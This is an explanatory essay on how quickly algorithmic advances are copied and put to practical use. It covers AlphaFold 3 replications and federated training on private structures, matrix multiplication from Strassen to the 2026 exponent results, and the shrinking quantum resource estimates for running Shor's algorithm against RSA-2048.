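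These dates show when people could first use each rival, which may be earlier than when any of them equalled AlphaFold 3. Understanding AI describes the early rivals as partial replications. AlphaFold 3 performs several tasks, which AlQuraishi said are "often in contention", so a copy can match it on one and fall short on another. DeepMind had the same difficulty when training AlphaFold 3. Some of the model's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving, so Abramson and colleagues had to adjust how often they used each kind of example.

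A fair comparison of published scores also has to account for training data and the number of attempts. To test how well AlphaFold 3 places drug-like molecules on proteins, DeepMind used 428 structures from 2021 or later, and it trained a separate version on data from before October 2019 so that none of the test structures were in the training data. If a rival model was trained on newer data, that data might include some of them. For antibodies, proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, DeepMind reported the top-ranked prediction from 1,000 starting points instead of the usual five, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000. A rival model run from only five starting points could score worse even if it were just as good.

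OpenFold3 took the longest of those in the table, partly because of the data. DeepMind had added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions to the training set, as well as many more alignments, and OpenFold had to recreate both. According to Understanding AI, OpenFold had to generate about 100 times as much data as for its first model. The project probably used about $17 million worth of donated compute, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset accounted for around $15 million of it. Anyone could download the original structures and sequences for free, but turning them into training data cost far more than most laboratories could afford.

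Drug companies helped pay because they didn't want to depend on Google. $17 million split 37 ways is about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI says is cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier. In return, members could vote on research priorities and use new models early. OpenFold releases its training data and code as well as its models, so the next team shouldn't have to pay for the dataset again.

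### Structures that drug companies keep private

The Protein Data Bank made all this copying much faster. It holds roughly 200,000 structures from decades of experiments that neither DeepMind nor its rivals had to repeat. This data helped DeepMind, then a newcomer, win the 2018 contest against academics who had worked on the problem for far longer, and it later helped those academics catch up.

Drug companies have determined hundreds of thousands of further structures and keep them secret. A company that studies a promising drug may record exactly how dozens of slightly different molecules attach to the same protein. Such examples are likely to be useful where AlphaFold 3's training data had the fewest examples. When some of the model's abilities declined during training, Abramson and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that the data included too few examples relevant to those abilities.

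Companies don't want to give their structures to competitors, so Apheris, a member of OpenFold, is using federated learning to train a version of OpenFold3 on several companies' data without putting the data in one place. In the usual form of federated learning, a coordinator sends every company the same model. Each company trains it on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to companies with more data, then sends out the updated model and the process repeats.

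Suppose one company has 3,000 structures and its training raises a particular weight by 0.04, while another has 1,000 structures and its training lowers the same weight by 0.02. The coordinator changes the weight by:

(3,000 / 4,000) × 0.04 + (1,000 / 4,000) × (−0.02) = +0.025

Neither company has seen the other's structures, but both get a model trained on all 4,000. The changes can still reveal something about the data behind them, so the companies may need extra safeguards.

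According to Understanding AI, only the companies that supply data will get the finished model. Without that data, outsiders couldn't reproduce the model even if they had a complete description of the method, a perfect implementation and the same chips. They might not even know how good it is, because companies rarely publish test results on their own structures.

The companies' gains will depend on what their structures add to the public archive. OpenFold's experiments suggest that another 100,000 ordinary proteins might make little difference, because the model did nearly as well with a small random sample. They also suggest that structures of a kind missing from the archive could help a lot. If the private collections consist mostly of the same few popular drug targets, they may be less valuable than their size implies.

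A rival without access to the private data would have to do the experiments itself. Suppose the useful part of the data is 10,000 structures, and 50 laboratories can each determine 20 a year. They would need ten years, however fast the rival's programmers worked. If 7.6% of the structures were nearly enough, as in OpenFold's test, the same laboratories could finish in about nine months. But that test used single proteins, and the rival would have to choose its 760 structures without knowing which the companies had found useful.

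## Faster matrix multiplication and its small practical gains

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a correct method for multiplying matrices that takes fewer multiplications than the ordinary one. It fits on half a page, runs on any computer, and can be coded by a student in an afternoon. Unlike AlphaFold, it can be copied without rebuilding any data, and nobody needs permission to run it. But at the matrix sizes many programs need, it saves little or no time.

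### Ordinary matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, a computer matches each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the paired numbers and adds up the results. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left entry of the answer is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and computing it takes eight multiplications and four additions. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, so doubling *n* requires eight times as many.

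Neural networks store their weights in matrices and multiply them by matrices that represent the input. According to *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025), such multiplications make up a significant fraction of the work in modern AI, and Nvidia's AI chips contain special units for them, called Tensor Cores. Even a modest reduction in this work would therefore save a lot of money.

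### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Call the entries of the first matrix *a*, *b* (top row) and *c*, *d* (bottom row), and those of the second *e*, *f* and *g*, *h*. Strassen's method computes seven products:

| Product | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| P₂ | (*c* + *d*)*e* | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| P₃ | *a*(*f* − *h*) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| P₄ | *d*(*g* − *e*) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
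| P₅ | (*a* + *b*)*h* | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| P₆ | (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| P₇ | (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries, by formulas that *A theoretical analysis on the resolution of parametric PDEs via Neural Networks* (2025) sets out:

- top left: P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇ = 19
- top right: P₃ + P₅ = 22
- bottom left: P₂ + P₄ = 43
- bottom right: P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆ = 50

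For example, the top-right entry is P₃ + P₅. P₃ is *af* − *ah* and P₅ is *ah* + *bh*, so *ah* cancels and leaves *af* + *bh*, the correct answer.

For single numbers this is a bad bargain, because it saves one multiplication and raises the additions and subtractions from four to 18. But the letters can also stand for matrices. A program can cut a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix into four 500 × 500 blocks and use the same formulas on the blocks. Multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them, so avoiding one of the eight block multiplications is now worth something. The program can then split the blocks again, and each level of splitting cuts the multiplications by another eighth:

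| Levels of splitting | Multiplications, compared with the ordinary method | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 (87.5%) | 1.14 times |
| 2 | 49/64 (76.6%) | 1.31 times |
| 3 | 343/512 (67.0%) | 1.49 times |

If *n* is 2ᵏ, the program can split the matrices *k* times and needs 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals *n*^(log₂7), or about *n*^2.807. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives totals of 1,073,741,824 multiplications with the ordinary method and 282,475,249 with Strassen's.

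### Where the saving goes

That comparison leaves out the additions. With additions included, the ordinary method takes about 2.15 billion operations at this size, and Strassen's takes 1.97 billion if the program splits the matrices all the way down to single numbers. The 74% reduction in multiplications is therefore only an 8% reduction in total operations.

Programmers can avoid most of this loss by stopping the splitting early. Each level of splitting replaces a block multiplication with extra additions, and *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that this reduces the total arithmetic only for matrices of at least 16 × 16 (13 × 13 for a later version with 15 additions). If a program splits 1,024 × 1,024 matrices into 16 × 16 blocks and multiplies those in the ordinary way, it needs 1.11 billion operations, about half as many as ordinary multiplication throughout.

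Measured results are much worse than that. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* lists seven earlier programs for ordinary processors and graphics chips, which began to beat the ordinary method only at matrix sizes of 896, 1,000, 1,006, 1,536, 5,000, 16,384 and 20,000. The paper attributes this to the time the programs spend moving data to and from memory.

The ordinary method can fetch a block of numbers once and use each number many times, whereas an addition uses each number only once. Suppose a program using the faster method splits two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices once. It avoids one multiplication of 500 × 500 blocks, which is about 250 million operations. Its 18 block additions involve 4.5 million pairs of numbers, and for each pair the computer reads two numbers and writes one, making 13.5 million transfers. If one transfer takes as long as 20 operations (an invented figure),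 the transfers take as long as 270 million operations, which cancels the saving. At 10,000 × 10,000, the avoided multiplication is 1,000 times larger but there are only 100 times as many transfers, so the faster method saves much more time than the transfers take.

Better chips can reduce the benefit of Strassen's method, which uses fewer multiplications but more additions. Tensor Cores speed up the multiplications but do little for the additions. AI programs also often multiply matrices too small for the method to save time.

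Rounding causes a separate problem. Suppose a computer keeps seven digits of every number, and that *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *f* = 1.234 and *h* = 1,000,000. The ordinary method gives the top-right entry as 1.234. Strassen's method first computes P₃ = 1.234 − 1,000,000, which the computer rounds to −999,998.8. Adding P₅ = 1,000,000 then gives 1.2, so two digits are lost. This loss doesn't matter in some calculations, and it doesn't happen in calculations with exact whole numbers. But a company that wants to use the method in existing software has to check that later steps don't depend on the lost digits.

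Even so, some numerical libraries include the method, and programmers have found ways to reduce its overhead. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) describes two earlier efforts on graphics chips as effective, including one by Huang and colleagues that needs no more main memory than the ordinary method. *FalconGEMM* (2026) claims in its title to surpass "hardware peaks", which presumably means that it finishes sooner than a chip could perform all the operations of the ordinary method. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* proposes building chips around Strassen's formulas, but then users need new machines and premise 4 no longer holds.

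### Better exponents and galactic algorithms

Mathematicians have spent more than half a century trying to lower the power in *n*^2.807. They call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication, or ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries and writing them down takes *n*² steps (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

The last column of the table shows how many times fewer operations each exponent would imply for multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices if only the exponent mattered.

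| Year | Who | Exponent | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 6 times |
| 1987 | Strassen | 2.479 | 121 times |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 315 times |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 328 times |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1,000 times |

The records from 1987 to August 2026 came from a technique Strassen named the laser method. It starts from a calculation that takes little work and contains many overlapping matrix products, makes many copies of it, and discards parts until the remaining products no longer overlap. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the exponent from 2.371339. Even for matrices with a million rows, that change alone would save about 0.2% of the work. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm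 through structured optimization* (2026) announced a further reduction of less than 0.00002, the same month OpenAI announced a much larger one.

OpenAI's proof, which the company credits to an unnamed AI model, avoids much of the discarding. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, isolated the proof's central idea and applied it to the calculation Strassen analysed in 1987. This lowered the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322, below anything achieved with the laser method in the 39 years since Strassen's analysis. As with Kani's theorem and SIKE, the material it built on had been in print for decades.

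None of the later methods in the table is of any practical use, because an exponent describes only how fast the number of operations grows. A method that takes *n*^2.25 operations and one that takes a trillion times as many have the same exponent. If a new method takes *C* × *n*^2.25 operations and the ordinary one takes *n*³, the new method takes fewer only when *n* is greater than *C*^(4/3). If *C* is a trillion, *n* has to exceed 10¹⁶, and a matrix of that size would have over 10³² entries, far more than all the computers in the world could store. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms, because they are faster only at sizes larger than anyone will ever need.

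OpenAI's proof didn't include a procedure to code. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), its 13 pages show that suitable algorithms exist without constructing one, and give "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but he calls it galactic too.

His construction shows where the enormous constants come from. It multiplies one polynomial (an expression such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*²) by several others using fewer multiplications than usual. For example, it can combine twelve polynomials into ten slightly longer ones, do ten multiplications, and use additions and subtractions to recover eleven answers in full and part of the twelfth. More generally, *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 answers. Repeating the trick in separate variables multiplies the gain, so two variables give 144 answers from 100 multiplications.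 With enough variables and repetitions, the exponent can get as close as desired to:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

This is about 2.367 for *c* = 10 and 2.261 for *c* = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as *c* grows without bound. The smallest problem the method can handle also grows with *c*. With *c* = 100 and, for illustration, eight variables, a single round of packing involves 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, polynomial multiplications.

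### How fast the mathematics spreads

OpenAI posted its result on 2 October 2026, according to Xataka, and mathematicians built on it within weeks. The original proof covered only matrices of complex numbers. On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended it to every number system in which division works, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can lower the exponent further. Pass's explicit algorithm followed on 30 October.

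Theorists can also use a new exponent almost at once. Many of their results state a running time in terms of ω, so they only have to substitute the smaller value. In September, for example, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), a study of finding hidden groups in networks, used the August record.

On 24 November OpenAI claimed that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) relied on part of that claim by the end of the month, but labelled it an assumption. The caution was justified, because Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that a search on 26 November found no published assessment by outside mathematicians. Kasanmascheff also reports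 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

Results about small matrices have spread quickly too. Researchers look for shortcuts in small matrices because they can use them to build methods for larger ones, such as 100 × 100, which are hard to devise directly, as the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine (2024). In October 2022 DeepMind described AlphaTensor, an AI system that learned by trial and error to find such methods. One multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's method needs when applied twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer posted an improvement on one of AlphaTensor's methods for 5 × 5 matrices.

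In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests determine which versions to keep. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. Its best-known result multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Samuel Winograd's 1968 method also uses 48, but it assumes that *xy* equals *yx*. That fails when *x* and *y* are blocks, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and applying it repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.792.

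A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had reduced the number of additions, subtractions and scalings to 204. But two levels of the 15-addition version of Strassen's method take 49 multiplications and 165 additions and subtractions. The newer method saves one multiplication in 49, about 2%, but adds 39 steps, each of which moves data through memory.

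### The results that changed software

Strassen's 1969 method reached some software, but there is little sign that the later records or the 4 × 4 methods have changed the standard libraries that AI programs use. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* warned readers not to expect OpenAI's work on the exponent to make ChatGPT or other computing faster immediately.

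Google reported that AlphaEvolve did speed up some of the code the company uses, including a matrix multiplication routine for training its Gemini models. The gain came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, not from the 48-multiplication method. Google owned the code and could time the new version against the old one, so it could deploy the discovery in few steps.

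Other teams have made matrix multiplication faster by rewriting the code for particular chips. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model and reinforcement learning to write such code, and reported an average speedup of 11.4% on Nvidia's A100 over the best version found by automatic tuning in Nvidia's own library. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) reported a speedup of about 5% on the newer B200 over the best setting of an Nvidia library, with faster results on 59 of 60 matrix shapes.

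One level of Strassen's method could give a speedup of at most 14%, even if additions and memory transfers took no time, so these percentages are less modest than they look beside a new exponent. The tuned code is faster at matrix sizes people already use, but much of the work may be specific to one chip, and programmers may have to repeat it for the next.

### The fast Fourier transform

A better exponent can also bring immediate practical gains, as it did with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. The Fourier transform takes a list of samples, such as loudness readings from a microphone, and calculates how much of each frequency the sound contains. Computing it directly takes *N*² multiplications, because each of the *N* results is a sum over all *N* samples.

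The FFT shares work between results. Take the samples 1, 2, 3 and 4. One result is their plain sum, 10, and another is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 = −2. Both can be built from the same two partial sums, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, since 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 − 6 = −2. The FFT splits the list into every other sample in this way, transforms each half, and uses both halves twice. It then treats each half the same way until only single samples remain. If *N* is a power of two, the list can be halved log₂*N* times, and each round of combining takes at most *N*/2 multiplications:

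| Samples | Direct method | FFT, at most | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 12 | 5 times |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 5,120 | 205 times |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 10.5 million | 105,000 times |

For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's method could cut multiplications by a factor of at most 3.8, and extra additions and memory traffic offset much of that reduction. For a list of 1,024 samples, about a fortieth of a second of CD-quality sound, the FFT cuts the multiplications in a Fourier transform by a factor of 205. It also needs fewer additions, so even a clumsy implementation on a 1960s computer could beat the direct method. Engineers could benefit on the problems and machines they already had, and the FFT became a routine part of audio, radio and medical imaging software.

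There may be much less left to gain from faster Fourier transforms. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI has also claimed a faster way to compute the transform, in which the number of operations grows almost as slowly as *N* times the square root of log *N*, and a proof that no method can beat that rate. For 1,024 samples, log₂*N* is 10 and its square root is about 3.2. If the two methods had equal constant factors, the new one would be roughly three times as fast as the FFT at that size, and a larger constant in the new method would reduce that gain.

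## Shor's factoring algorithm and the replacement of encryption

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor announced an algorithm that would break much of the encryption on the internet. It needs a quantum computer, and more than 30 years later nobody has built one anywhere near large enough. The fast Fourier transform, by contrast, was useful at once because engineers in 1965 already had computers that could run it, though Shor's algorithm also depends on a Fourier transform.

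Only the last of the four premises fails here, because the machine needed to run the algorithm is missing. Shor described the whole method, other researchers have written it out as code, and copies are free. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, from July 2026, even covers the attack on full-sized keys in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Shor wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer, although the laws of physics seemed to allow it.

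The delay has given governments and companies time to replace the encryption at risk. Browser makers completed much of their part in about two years, while a draft US plan sets a 2035 deadline for other systems.

### How RSA depends on factoring

RSA lets strangers send someone a secret message using a key she has made public. To create the key, she picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them. She publishes the product, *N*, and keeps the primes to herself.

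Suppose her primes are 3 and 11, so *N* is 33, and she also publishes the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, a friend calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power of her private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

In a small example of RSA encryption, the key's owner uses the primes 3 and 11 to work out her private exponent. She calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then picks 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent, also 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor the public number *N*, here 33, into 3 and 11 can do the same. In RSA-2048, a common version, *N* has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal ones, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

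### Finding the factors of 15 from a period

In Shor's algorithm, a quantum computer finds the length of a repeating pattern, called its period, and an ordinary computer uses the period to calculate the factors.

To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2, and divide its powers by 15. The powers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The pattern repeats every four steps, so the period is 4 and 2⁴ − 1 must be a multiple of 15. It also splits neatly in two:

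2⁴ − 1 = (2² − 1)(2² + 1) = 3 × 5

The numbers in the brackets aren't always factors. With 21, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every six steps, and (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9. The 9 isn't a factor of 21, but the largest number that divides both is 3, and a computer can find such common divisors quickly even for enormous numbers.

Some choices fail, such as 14 when factoring 15. The remainders of its powers divided by 15 repeat every two steps, which leads to the product 13 × 15 and gives only the factors 1 and 15. For a product of two different odd primes, a random choice works at least half the time, so a few tries are usually enough.

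Finding the period is the hard part. An ordinary computer could list remainders until they repeat, but for RSA-2048 the period would normally be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Eight qubits can hold a combination of all the numbers from 0 to 255, and one pass of the calculation produces the remainders for all 256 powers. That isn't useful yet, because reading the qubits gives only one power, at random, and its remainder.

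Before reading its qubits, the machine applies a Fourier transform, which makes most of the possible readings cancel out, as the crest of one wave cancels the trough of another. The remaining readings are the multiples of 256 ÷ 4, which are 0, 64, 128 and 192. An ordinary computer then divides the reading by 256. A reading of 64 gives 1/4 and 192 gives 3/4, and both indicate a period of 4. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 2² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1, so the program tries multiples of 2. If the reading is 0, the machine has to run again.

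Longer keys are the usual answer to better factoring methods, but they would do little against Shor's algorithm. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Google researcher Gidney (2025) estimated that doubling the key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would require about twice as many error-corrected qubits and six times as many of the most resource-intensive operations.

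### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

In 2001 researchers used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 on a quantum computer made of seven atomic nuclei in a molecule. *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance* describes factoring 15 as the simplest meaningful case and cautions that the result doesn't show that the machine can be scaled up.

In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (August 2025), Gidney argued that nobody had genuinely factored 21, the next candidate after 15. Factoring 15 is unusually easy because the algorithm multiplies by a series of constants, which for 15 can be 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, and the other two steps have shortcuts that take little computation. For 21, the constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, with no 1s. Gidney's program for 21 needs 2,405 operations that link two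 qubits, over 100 times as many as the one for 15.

Several papers claim to have factored 21. As far as Gidney knows, they all used shortcuts that depend on information equivalent to knowing the answer. Judging progress by the largest number factored would have shown almost none in 24 years, even though the machines and the algorithm both improved a great deal.

### From 20 million qubits to one million

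Qubits are prone to errors, and a long calculation would fail without error correction. An error-correcting code stores one logical qubit in many physical qubits, so the machine can detect and repair a fault in any one of them. This is why the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 run to thousands or millions of physical qubits.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations, and a round of error checking every microsecond. In May 2025 Gidney kept all these assumptions and, through better algorithms and error correction alone, cut the estimate to fewer than one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week.

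One way researchers reduced the number of qubits was by changing the arithmetic. The 2019 method needed more than 6,000 logical qubits because it kept several numbers as long as *N* in memory. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to work instead with remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 23 × 41 = 943. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 leaves remainders of 2, 1 and 10 for 23, and 6, 8 and 2 for 41. Multiplying these in pairs gives 12, 8 and 20, and dividing those by the same primes leaves 5, 8 and 7, the same remainders as for 943. The quantum computer can handle one small prime at a time and reuse the same qubits for the next.

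This version needed a little over 1,000 logical qubits but about two trillion Toffoli gates, compared with three billion for the 2019 method. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive operation on three qubits, and researchers count these gates to measure how much computation an algorithm needs. Gidney's version is a compromise, with about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates.

He also packed idle qubits more tightly, as his budget shows:

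| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or equivalent space | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 |

The idle qubits alone would have taken up 1.7 million physical qubits at the density of active storage. Gidney rounded his total up to a million for safety. The method combines the results of nine good runs of about 12 hours each. Gidney allowed for an occasional failure and expected to need roughly ten runs, or five days.

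This changes what a forecaster should conclude from premise 4. If a country had owned a million-qubit machine in April 2025, the best comparable estimate would have implied that RSA-2048 was safe from it. A month later, the best estimate would have implied that the same machine could break it. The lack of a large enough machine gives forecasters advance warning only while existing machines are far too small, because a single paper can close much of the remaining gap.

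### The estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under his assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) claimed that fewer than 100,000 would be enough, with the same error rate and speed. Its design uses a more efficient family of error-correcting codes. These codes generally need connections between distant qubits, which Gidney's assumptions ruled out, so the result doesn't contradict his.

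Two later estimates rely on different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers atoms that lasers hold and move around. The lasers can bring any two atoms together, but each round of error checking would take a millisecond, 1,000 times as long as in Gidney's machine. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) considers superconducting circuits. These circuits strongly suppress bit-flips (a 0 becoming a 1 or the reverse), so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct one other kind of error.

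| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Notable assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Links only between neighbours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | Many operations at once |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller machine | 11,000–14,000 | Years | Few operations at once |
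| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | A bit-flip about once in 100 years |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, extra protection | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | A bit-flip about once an hour |

The 100-year assumption is very optimistic. The best time reported by Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. That is less than a millionth of the assumed time, though close to what the 45,000-qubit version needs. Alice & Bob builds cat qubits, so it has an interest in presenting them favorably, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

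Google has begun to withhold its best methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Elliptic-curve encryption uses shorter keys than RSA, which makes it an easier target for a quantum computer. Google's team kept its circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check the circuits' claimed size without seeing them.

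Google's secrecy makes premise 1 false by design, but it may not have delayed others for long. One of Google's circuits used up to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. By October, Pappalardo and colleagues had described an approach to the same problem that used 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million Toffoli gates.

Software may also improve faster from now on. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra used language models to redesign quantum circuits for eight tasks. The models cut the combined use of qubits and time by factors of about four to more than 9,100. Large gains are easier to find in designs that few people have tried to improve, so these results are weak evidence about possible gains in factoring, which specialists have been refining since 1994.

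### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, one of the leading machines, has 98 qubits. Google's Willow chip has 105, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, and IBM's Nighthawk has 120. IBM has also built Condor, a chip with 1,121 qubits. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them. They also report that physicists have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms.

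In October 2026 Quantinuum announced that a logical qubit on Helios had stored information with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Gidney's calculation allows one per million billion, five billion times fewer. Storing information is also easier than computing with it. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed about seven times in 100,000.

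The number of operations is further from the target than the number of qubits. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced an experiment with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, an operation that is hard to protect from errors. Each run of Gidney's method takes about 700 million Toffoli gates, and each Toffoli needs at least four T gates:

4 × 700 million / 468 ≈ 6 million

A single run therefore needs 20 times as many logical qubits as IBM used, but six million times as many T gates. The US Department of Energy is running a competition with a goal of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 difficult operations by the end of 2028, according to OKDiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. A team that met that goal would still need thousands of times as many difficult operations for a single run.

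Progress need not be gradual, because adding physical qubits to a logical qubit can reduce errors very quickly once the hardware is good enough. On Quantinuum's Helios computer, each step up in code size cut errors about twelvefold. The company projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, but nobody has built a machine that large to test this.

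### Gallager's codes and the wait for faster chips

An older algorithm became practical only after ordinary computers improved. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager, an engineer at MIT, published low-density parity-check codes, a way to correct errors in messages sent over a noisy channel. The sender adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If bits 1, 2 and 3 form one group and bits 3, 4 and 5 another, flipping bit 3 gives both groups an odd number of 1s, so the receiver can guess which bit is wrong.

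In a real message, thousands of bits belong to overlapping groups, and several may be wrong at once. The receiver has to revise its guesses repeatedly until all the groups are even. That was too much work for the equipment of the day, and most engineers forgot about the codes. Researchers rediscovered them in the 1990s, when computers were far faster, and they are now a standard part of Wi-Fi, 5G phones and satellite television.

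Gallager's codes did not require a new kind of machine. Chip makers were improving their products for other customers, so a forecaster in 1965 could have estimated roughly when decoding would become affordable. But because so few people remembered the codes, affordable hardware may have arrived some time before anyone thought to use it for them. Quantum computers do not yet have a similar market driving steady improvement.

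A lack of suitable hardware held these codes back for 30 years, but quantum versions of them now reduce the hardware that Shor's algorithm needs. Webster, Cain and Pappalardo, each with colleagues, used them to fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones.

### NIST's standards and the deadlines

NIST launched its search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, is the final form of the key-exchange method Kyber. The other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. A programmer can code these algorithms in weeks, but finding their weaknesses can take years. SIKE, another candidate, was under review for more than four years before anyone broke it.

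In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030, meaning that organisations should move away from them, and to disallow them after 2035. The second date is 19 years after the search for replacements began. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports these dates because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

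Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit computer by 2033. If IBM succeeds and the machine is suited to a method like Webster and colleagues', it could break RSA-2048 two years before NIST's final deadline. Technology companies often miss such targets, but estimates of the number of qubits needed have also been falling.

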